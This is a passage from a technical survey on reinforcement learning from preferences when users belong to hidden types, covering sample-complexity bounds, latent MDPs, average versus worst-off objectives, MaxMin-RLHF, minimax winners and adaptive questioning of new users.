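up to logarithms, where Z is the number of possible reward values. The first factor alone rises quickly with the number of types. For the two-door robot, SA is 12, so (SA)^d is 12 for one type, 1,728 for two, 248,832 for three and about five billion for five.

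Some cases need fewer comparisons. With two equally common types, where averages and covariances are enough, the exponent falls from 3 to 2. If each type always gives the same reward for the same action, the exponent grows only with the logarithm of M. User types are usually thought of this way, each with one fixed reward function.

Part of the growth is unavoidable. Kwon and colleagues also proved that some tasks require at least

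$$\frac{(SA)^{\Omega(\sqrt{M})}}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, where Ω(√M) means an exponent that grows at least in proportion to √M. A smaller example shows the idea behind the proof. Take the four equally common types from earlier, which value three things at (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and let the agent choose among ten actions at each of three steps. One action per step earns the type's value, and the other nine give 0 or 1 by a coin flip. Any one or two of the correct actions also look like coin flips. Only all three together show a pattern, because their total is always even. The agent may therefore have to try up to 1,000 combinations, each of them several times.

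Finding the pattern raises the agent's expected return from 1.5 to 1.75. After two correct actions, the agent can predict what the third would earn. It takes the third correct action if that would earn 1 and gambles on another action if it would earn 0.

### Why the agent need not identify the types

The data often don't determine the mixture of types, even with unlimited episodes. In many tasks the agent can visit a state only once per episode, so it never sees how the same person would judge that state a second time. Suppose going through a door ends the episode, and half of the episodes that end this way earn 1 while the rest earn 0. The agent would observe the same thing whether half the people like the door and half don't, or everyone's reward depends on a coin flip.

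A difference between mixtures that the agent can't observe during an episode doesn't affect its return, because the agent can't react to it. Kwon and colleagues proved that if two mixtures have nearly the same moments up to order d, every history-dependent policy produces nearly the same distribution of trajectories and rewards under both. A policy that is best for an estimated mixture is therefore nearly best for the true one if their moments nearly match. Learning such a policy also takes fewer episodes than identifying the types. For two equally common types, the number grows with 1/ε² instead of the 1/ε⁴ needed to recover the types accurately.

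The guarantee covers only the average return, but which explanation of the door is true matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know whether some group is badly served. The algorithm shows how many comparisons are enough, but it isn't a practical method, because its search for a matching mixture may take time exponential in the number of states and actions.

None of these results has been proved for comparisons. The agent in a reward-mixing task sees a reward after each step and can multiply rewards together to estimate moments, while a trajectory comparison gives one noisy bit about the difference between two sums of rewards. The results suggest that the number of comparisons needed also grows rapidly with the number of types, and that learning a good policy may not require identifying the types. The lower bound seems more likely to carry over than the other results, because comparisons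 contain less information than rewards. But it would still need its own proof, because an annotator judges both trajectories in a comparison with the same tastes, while two reward-mixing episodes may come from different types.

### When the system can see who the user is

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, consider a different setting, in which the system observes a description of the user, such as a profile, but not whether the user is satisfied. At the end of an episode it gets a signal such as a short comment or a follow-up question, and users express satisfaction in different ways. The hidden reward is either 0 or 1 and depends only on the user, the final state and the final action.

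The learner first finds policies that reliably reach each final state. In each of these states, it tries actions at random and learns to guess from the user's reaction which action it took. If most actions fail, a reaction that points to a few particular actions probably means success. This lets the learner estimate the reward and train a policy, with a total regret of about T^(3/4) over T episodes. Halving the average regret per episode therefore takes 16 times as many episodes.

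The method fails if success is as common as failure, because there is then no way to tell which reaction is the good one. The designer has to supply the reward in states where all actions are equally good. The bound is of little use for estimating how many comparisons would reveal a hidden user type, because it applies to a visible context and feedback other than comparisons.

### The cases with and without bounds

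| Feedback | Hidden context | Bounds available |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory comparisons | None | Regret and data bounds, from Pacchiano and colleagues onwards |
| Linked trajectory comparisons, recorded in advance | Each person has their own weights | Loss of each person's policy, by Park and colleagues |
| Anonymous trajectory comparisons | Types mixed together | One compromise policy, by Wang and colleagues |
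| Linked one-step comparisons | Groups with the same preferences | Loss for one user, by Liu and colleagues |
| Numerical reward at each step | New type in each episode | Average return of an adaptive policy, by Kwon and colleagues |
| Trajectory comparisons | New type in each episode | None of these works |

The bounds for partially observed reward-states cover trajectory comparisons only if the visible history determines the hidden state, so they don't apply when the hidden state is a fixed user type.

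In the last row, the agent would have to learn from comparisons how people's tastes at different steps are related, and then adapt to a new person within an episode. Park and colleagues' theorem comes closest to covering this case, but it assumes that the learner already has n comparisons from everyone it serves. A bound for this case would have to count the questions needed to learn what types of user exist separately from those the learner asks each new user before it has to act.

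## Choosing a policy when the user's type is unknown

Even if the learner has every user type's reward function and share of the population, a new user's type is still unknown. The right policy then depends on the developer's goal and on whether the agent can learn something about the user before committing to a course of action.

### Four aims

Let V_m(π) be the expected return of policy π for a user of type m, and let w_m be that type's share of the population. A developer could aim for any of the following:

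1. The highest average return, which means maximising Σ w_m V_m(π).
2. The highest return for the worst-off type, which means maximising the smallest of the V_m(π).
3. One policy per type, which means maximising V_m(π) separately for each m.
4. A history-dependent policy that finds out the user's type during the episode and then acts on it.

The third aim is possible only if something reveals the user's type before the episode starts. The fourth widens the choice of policies but provides no criterion for judging them, so the developer still has to consider how well each policy does on average or for the worst-off type.

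To keep the numbers simple, replace the two-door robot's step rewards with a single payoff of 1 if it uses the door its user prefers and 0 if it uses the other. The robot can also ask the user which door to take, at a cost of 0.1. If the two types are equally common, a blind choice averages 0.5, while asking first gives everyone 0.9. If 60% of users prefer the top door, the four aims lead to different policies:

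| Aim | Policy | Top-door users | Bottom-door users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average, without asking | Always top | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Best for the worst-off, without asking | Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One policy per type, type known | The user's door | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| History-dependent | Ask, then go | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Always choosing the majority's door gives an average reward of 1 minus the minority's share of users. Asking the user first therefore raises the average only if it reduces the reward by less than that share. If the goal is instead to maximize the reward of the worst-off type, the alternative to asking is a coin toss, which gives each type an expected reward of 0.5. Asking is then better whenever it reduces the reward by less than 0.5, however small the minority is.

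| Minority share | Cost of asking | Highest average | Best for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | Ask (0.9) | Ask (0.9) |
| 40% | 0.45 | Majority's door (0.6) | Ask (0.55) |
| 5% | 0.1 | Majority's door (0.95) | Ask (0.9) |
| 5% | 0.6 | Majority's door (0.95) | Toss a coin (0.5) |

*Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the third aim. Its agent operates a smartphone and receives its user's type as a label, either privacy-first or convenience-first. People acting out the two roles recorded one trajectory per role for each of 151 tasks. The privacy-first trajectories contain extra steps, such as refusing permissions or logging out, so the two types need different actions for the same task. In one illustrated task, the two trajectories begin with the same steps and diverge at a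 privacy-sensitive decision. An agent that didn't know the user's type could wait until that point to ask, and wouldn't have to ask in episodes that ended earlier.

### What an answer is worth

Real answers are noisy, so the agent needs to track the probability of each type. It starts with each type's share and updates these probabilities after each answer, using the same calculation as the E-step of expectation-maximisation.

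Suppose users name their true preference 80% of the time. With equally common types, one question now yields 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 after the penalty for asking, which is still better than the 0.5 from not asking. But if only 5% of users prefer the bottom door and the user answers "bottom", the belief in that type rises from 0.05 to just 0.17. A robot that maximises average reward should still use the top door, so a single question is useless even if asking carries no penalty. The robot would switch only after three "bottom" answers in a row. A small minority can therefore lose out even when the agent asks, because one answer may not outweigh the prior.

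*RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) analyses this kind of problem for agents that see numerical rewards. The belief update is the same, except that it uses the probabilities of each observed reward and transition instead of the probabilities of an answer. The paper also bounds how much an agent can lose by ignoring the history. If there are M equally common types and no reward is negative, the best memoryless policy earns at least 1/M of what the best history-dependent policy earns. This is because, for at least one type, the policy designed for that type earns at least as much as the history-dependent policy earns on average, and using it for everyone preserves at least 1/M of that. The loss can be nearly this large. With ten doors and ten equally common types, a blind choice earns 0.1, while asking which door to use earns 0.9.

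Finding the best history-dependent policy exactly is intractable in general (PSPACE-hard), even when the agent knows every type's rewards and transitions. Kwon and colleagues point to approximate methods, but the running time of the one they analyse grows exponentially with the number of types.

The best policy and its value also depend on when the user's type is revealed, as *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out. A robot that learns the type at the start earns a reward of 1. If it instead gets a complaint after the episode, it has already chosen without knowing the type, and the complaint helps only if the same user returns. *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (2022) studies one-step choices with numerical rewards, as on a website that can make only a few recommendations before a visitor leaves. In long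 sessions the agent can do almost as well as if it knew the type, but in short ones it can do no better than the best history-dependent policy.

### Protecting the worst-off type

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) applies the second aim to language models, treating each answer as a single step. It first uses expectation-maximisation on linked comparisons to sort people into groups and fit a reward to each group. Then, in every round of training, it updates the policy to improve the reward of the group that the current policy serves worst. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. For the two-door robot, this procedure would make the probability of using the top door oscillate around 0.5.

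The paper also proves a lower bound on how much a group loses under a single pooled reward. The bound increases as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. In experiments with two groups of users simulated by GPT-4, a pooled reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's when the groups were the same size. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 72% and 42%.

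The team then trained a seven-billion-parameter model and measured how often each group preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's. The table gives the results for three pairs of groups.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Pooled, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

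The max-min rewards came from equally large groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. The improvements over it are weak evidence because they are mostly a few percentage points on a test of 50 prompts. Max-min training also didn't make either group worse off, probably because the groups' wishes were compatible. In another experiment by the team, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both. No such compromise is possible with the two doors. If 99% of users want the top door and the robot can't ask, protecting the other 1% lowers the average from 0.99 to 0.5.

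Max-min also gives every type in the list the same protection. If a few mislabelled clips lead the learner to infer a type that nobody belongs to, the policy may lower real users' returns to raise that type's return.

### Winning comparisons without a reward function

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) works directly with the probability that people prefer one whole trajectory to another, instead of using a reward function. The goal is to find a minimax winner, also called a von Neumann winner, which is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

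Even when pooled preferences are cyclic, there is a policy that no alternative beats by a majority. Suppose three equally large groups rank three routes as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, and no reward function can reproduce all three results. An unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit gives the routes equal scores, so a tiny error in the fit decides which one the trained policy takes, and that route loses to another by two to one. A policy that instead chooses each route with probability one third ties with all three.

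Finding a minimax winner normally means training two policies against each other. Swamy and colleagues proved that one policy playing against itself is enough, because the game is symmetric. Their practical algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record a trajectory.
2. Compare it with each trajectory in a queue of recent ones, typically 10 to 100.
3. Take its average result in these comparisons as its reward, and divide that equally among its steps.
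4. Update the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and replace the oldest trajectory in the queue with the new one.

An idealised version of the algorithm, whose policy can depend on the whole history, comes within 8H√(log A / T) of a minimax winner after T rounds, where H is the number of steps and A the number of actions. For ten steps and three actions, bringing this bound below 0.1 takes about 700,000 rounds. In simulations with three groups and three options, the algorithm found the minimax winner almost exactly, while a policy trained on a fitted reward usually settled on a single option. The algorithm also did better than the fitted-reward policy when preferences depended on the history, for example when the simulated annotator preferred high rewards early in a trajectory but low ones in its last quarter. When some answers were wrong at random, it did noticeably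 worse than the fitted-reward policy on some tasks. In all these tests a program supplied new comparisons throughout training, and collecting them from people would be expensive.

A minimax winner can still leave half the users dissatisfied. Swamy and colleagues motivate their approach with this problem, noting that a slightly wrong reward model could cause it in an evenly divided population. But if half the users prefer each door, a policy that always uses the top door wins exactly half its comparisons, so it is a minimax winner, just as a coin toss is.

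The method can also discourage asking, because it counts how many people prefer a trajectory, not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 60% of users prefer the top door, and each user judges without error which of two policies would serve them better. Top-door users prefer a robot that always goes up to one that asks first, because the question lowers their reward by 0.1. "Always top" therefore beats "ask first" by 60 to 40 and is the minimax winner, although asking would raise the average reward from 0.6 to 0.9. With Bradley-Terry noise and β = 1, asking would win 57% of these comparisons, because top-door users would choose almost at random while bottom-door users would usually choose asking.

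### For and against averaging

Unlike a count of wins, an average reflects how much people care. People who didn't yet know their own type and wanted the highest expected return would also choose the policy with the highest average. Rare types affect the average in proportion to their numbers, so a type inferred by mistake does little harm.

One objection to averaging rewards is that when both sides have equally much at stake, the majority gets its way, as bottom-door users do when the robot can't ask. Pooling labels, by contrast, can favour the majority's choice even where the average reward favours the minority's, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed with the college grant. Low accuracy for minorities under a pooled reward is therefore an argument against pooling labels, and only partly against averaging rewards.

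A second objection is that comparisons don't put the types' rewards on a common scale, so an average favours whichever group has the larger numbers. Max-min favours the group with the smaller ones. If the fit doubles the rewards of top-door users, max-min equalises the two groups' returns by using the top door only a third of the time.

Unlike averaging, max-min can choose a different policy when a constant is added to one type's rewards. If the fit adds 1 to bottom-door users' rewards, giving them 1 and 2 for the two outcomes instead of 0 and 1, they never appear worse off than top-door users, and max-min sends everyone through the top door. Comparisons of equal-length clips cannot determine this constant. A developer could rescale each type's return so that a random policy scores 0 and the type's own best policy scores 1, but this assumes that every type has the same amount to gain.

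Giving each user the policy for their type avoids these problems. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours this approach and suggests that systems ask clarifying questions and offer options instead of requiring users to state their preferences in advance. Users also have little reason to misreport when their answers affect only their own episodes.

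### Questions for a new user

When there are many possible user types, the agent has to choose its questions well. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li et al., 2026) presents a method, CAPE, that does this for single chatbot answers. CAPE uses earlier users' complete preference profiles to learn which preferences tend to occur together. It then asks a new user the question whose answer is expected to be most informative, updates its beliefs and repeats. For example, if the user dislikes a conversational tone, it next asks about formal definitions. After five questions, CAPE predicts the user's whole profile, including preferences it never asked about.

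The team tested CAPE with simulated users on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems. On a scale where a generic answer scores 0 and an answer based on the user's true profile scores 100, CAPE averaged 80.8, compared with 68.5 for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. However, using the population's average profile without asking anything scored about 75.5. Five questions therefore added about five points, so asking them is worthwhile only if the inconvenience to the user is worth less than about one point per question. Choosing the questions adaptively instead of at random saved about one question per user. Bose and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which 29% of leading models' attempts to ask about preferences led to answers that suited the user less well than generic ones.

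CAPE asks about preferences directly. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, adapt to a new task using comparisons of whole trajectories. They train a transformer on many tasks with different hidden goals. One network estimates the reward of each step from a pair of trajectories and a label marking the better one. A second uses trajectories with these estimated rewards to choose actions. Neither network's parameters change on a new task. If each goal represents what one type of user wants, this is a way to infer the type from a few comparisons.

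In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach an unfamiliar target, the system received at most three recorded trajectories with preference labels and did considerably better than a standard algorithm trained from scratch for 1,000 episodes. Labels for single steps worked better than labels for whole trajectories. A program generated all the labels. The arm's training trajectories came from policies that had already partly learned each task, so the direction of movement may have revealed the target as much as the labels did. The system also can't choose what to ask, which Dong and colleagues leave to future work.

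*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) similarly adapts a reward model for one-step choices by including example comparisons in its input. The model estimates a distribution for the probability that one answer is better, which could help a system decide whether to ask again.

### Preferences that shift during use

A user's type may also change after the agent has identified it. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that when this happens, an agent that never uses feedback on its actions makes mistakes at a constant rate. Suppose a user switches from the top door to the bottom door at a random point in 100 episodes. Without feedback, a robot following even the best schedule uses the wrong door about 25 times on average, while a robot that changes doors after its first complaint makes one mistake. In general, if the feedback is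 clear, the number of mistakes grows with the number of switches rather than the number of episodes.

In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) use recent states to infer the changing weights on several objectives. In a simulated maze, sudden events such as a shorter deadline or a surge of hazards change what the agent should prioritise. Their agent reached the goal in 59.0% of episodes, while the main alternatives did so in about 1% or less. In a simpler task, choosing whether to queue for food or cut in, it succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the best alternative.

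However, this agent works out which priorities suit its situation, not what a particular person wants. Its training favours weights that give a high weighted return. The same rule would make the two-door robot favour whichever door it reaches more easily, regardless of the user.

Bui and Huynh (2026), in *BECON*, do start from a preference that the user has stated, but treat it as possibly out of date. Their agent infers its own estimate from recent history and mixes the two:

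$$\tilde\omega = (1-\alpha)\,\omega_{\text{stated}} + \alpha\,\omega_{\text{inferred}},$$

where α shrinks as the estimate becomes less certain. If the user has asked for a weight of 0.8 on speed and the agent infers 0.4, it uses 0.5 when α is 0.75 and 0.7 when α is 0.25. The agent adjusts its safety limit in the same way. Bui and Huynh report better results than existing methods on simulated control tasks with drifting preferences. The history contains past states, actions, rewards, costs and stated preferences. The reward for each objective is the same whatever weight the user puts on it, so only the earlier statements carry direct evidence of what the user wants. If those statements are all out of date in the same way, the agent would need a new answer from the user to find out.
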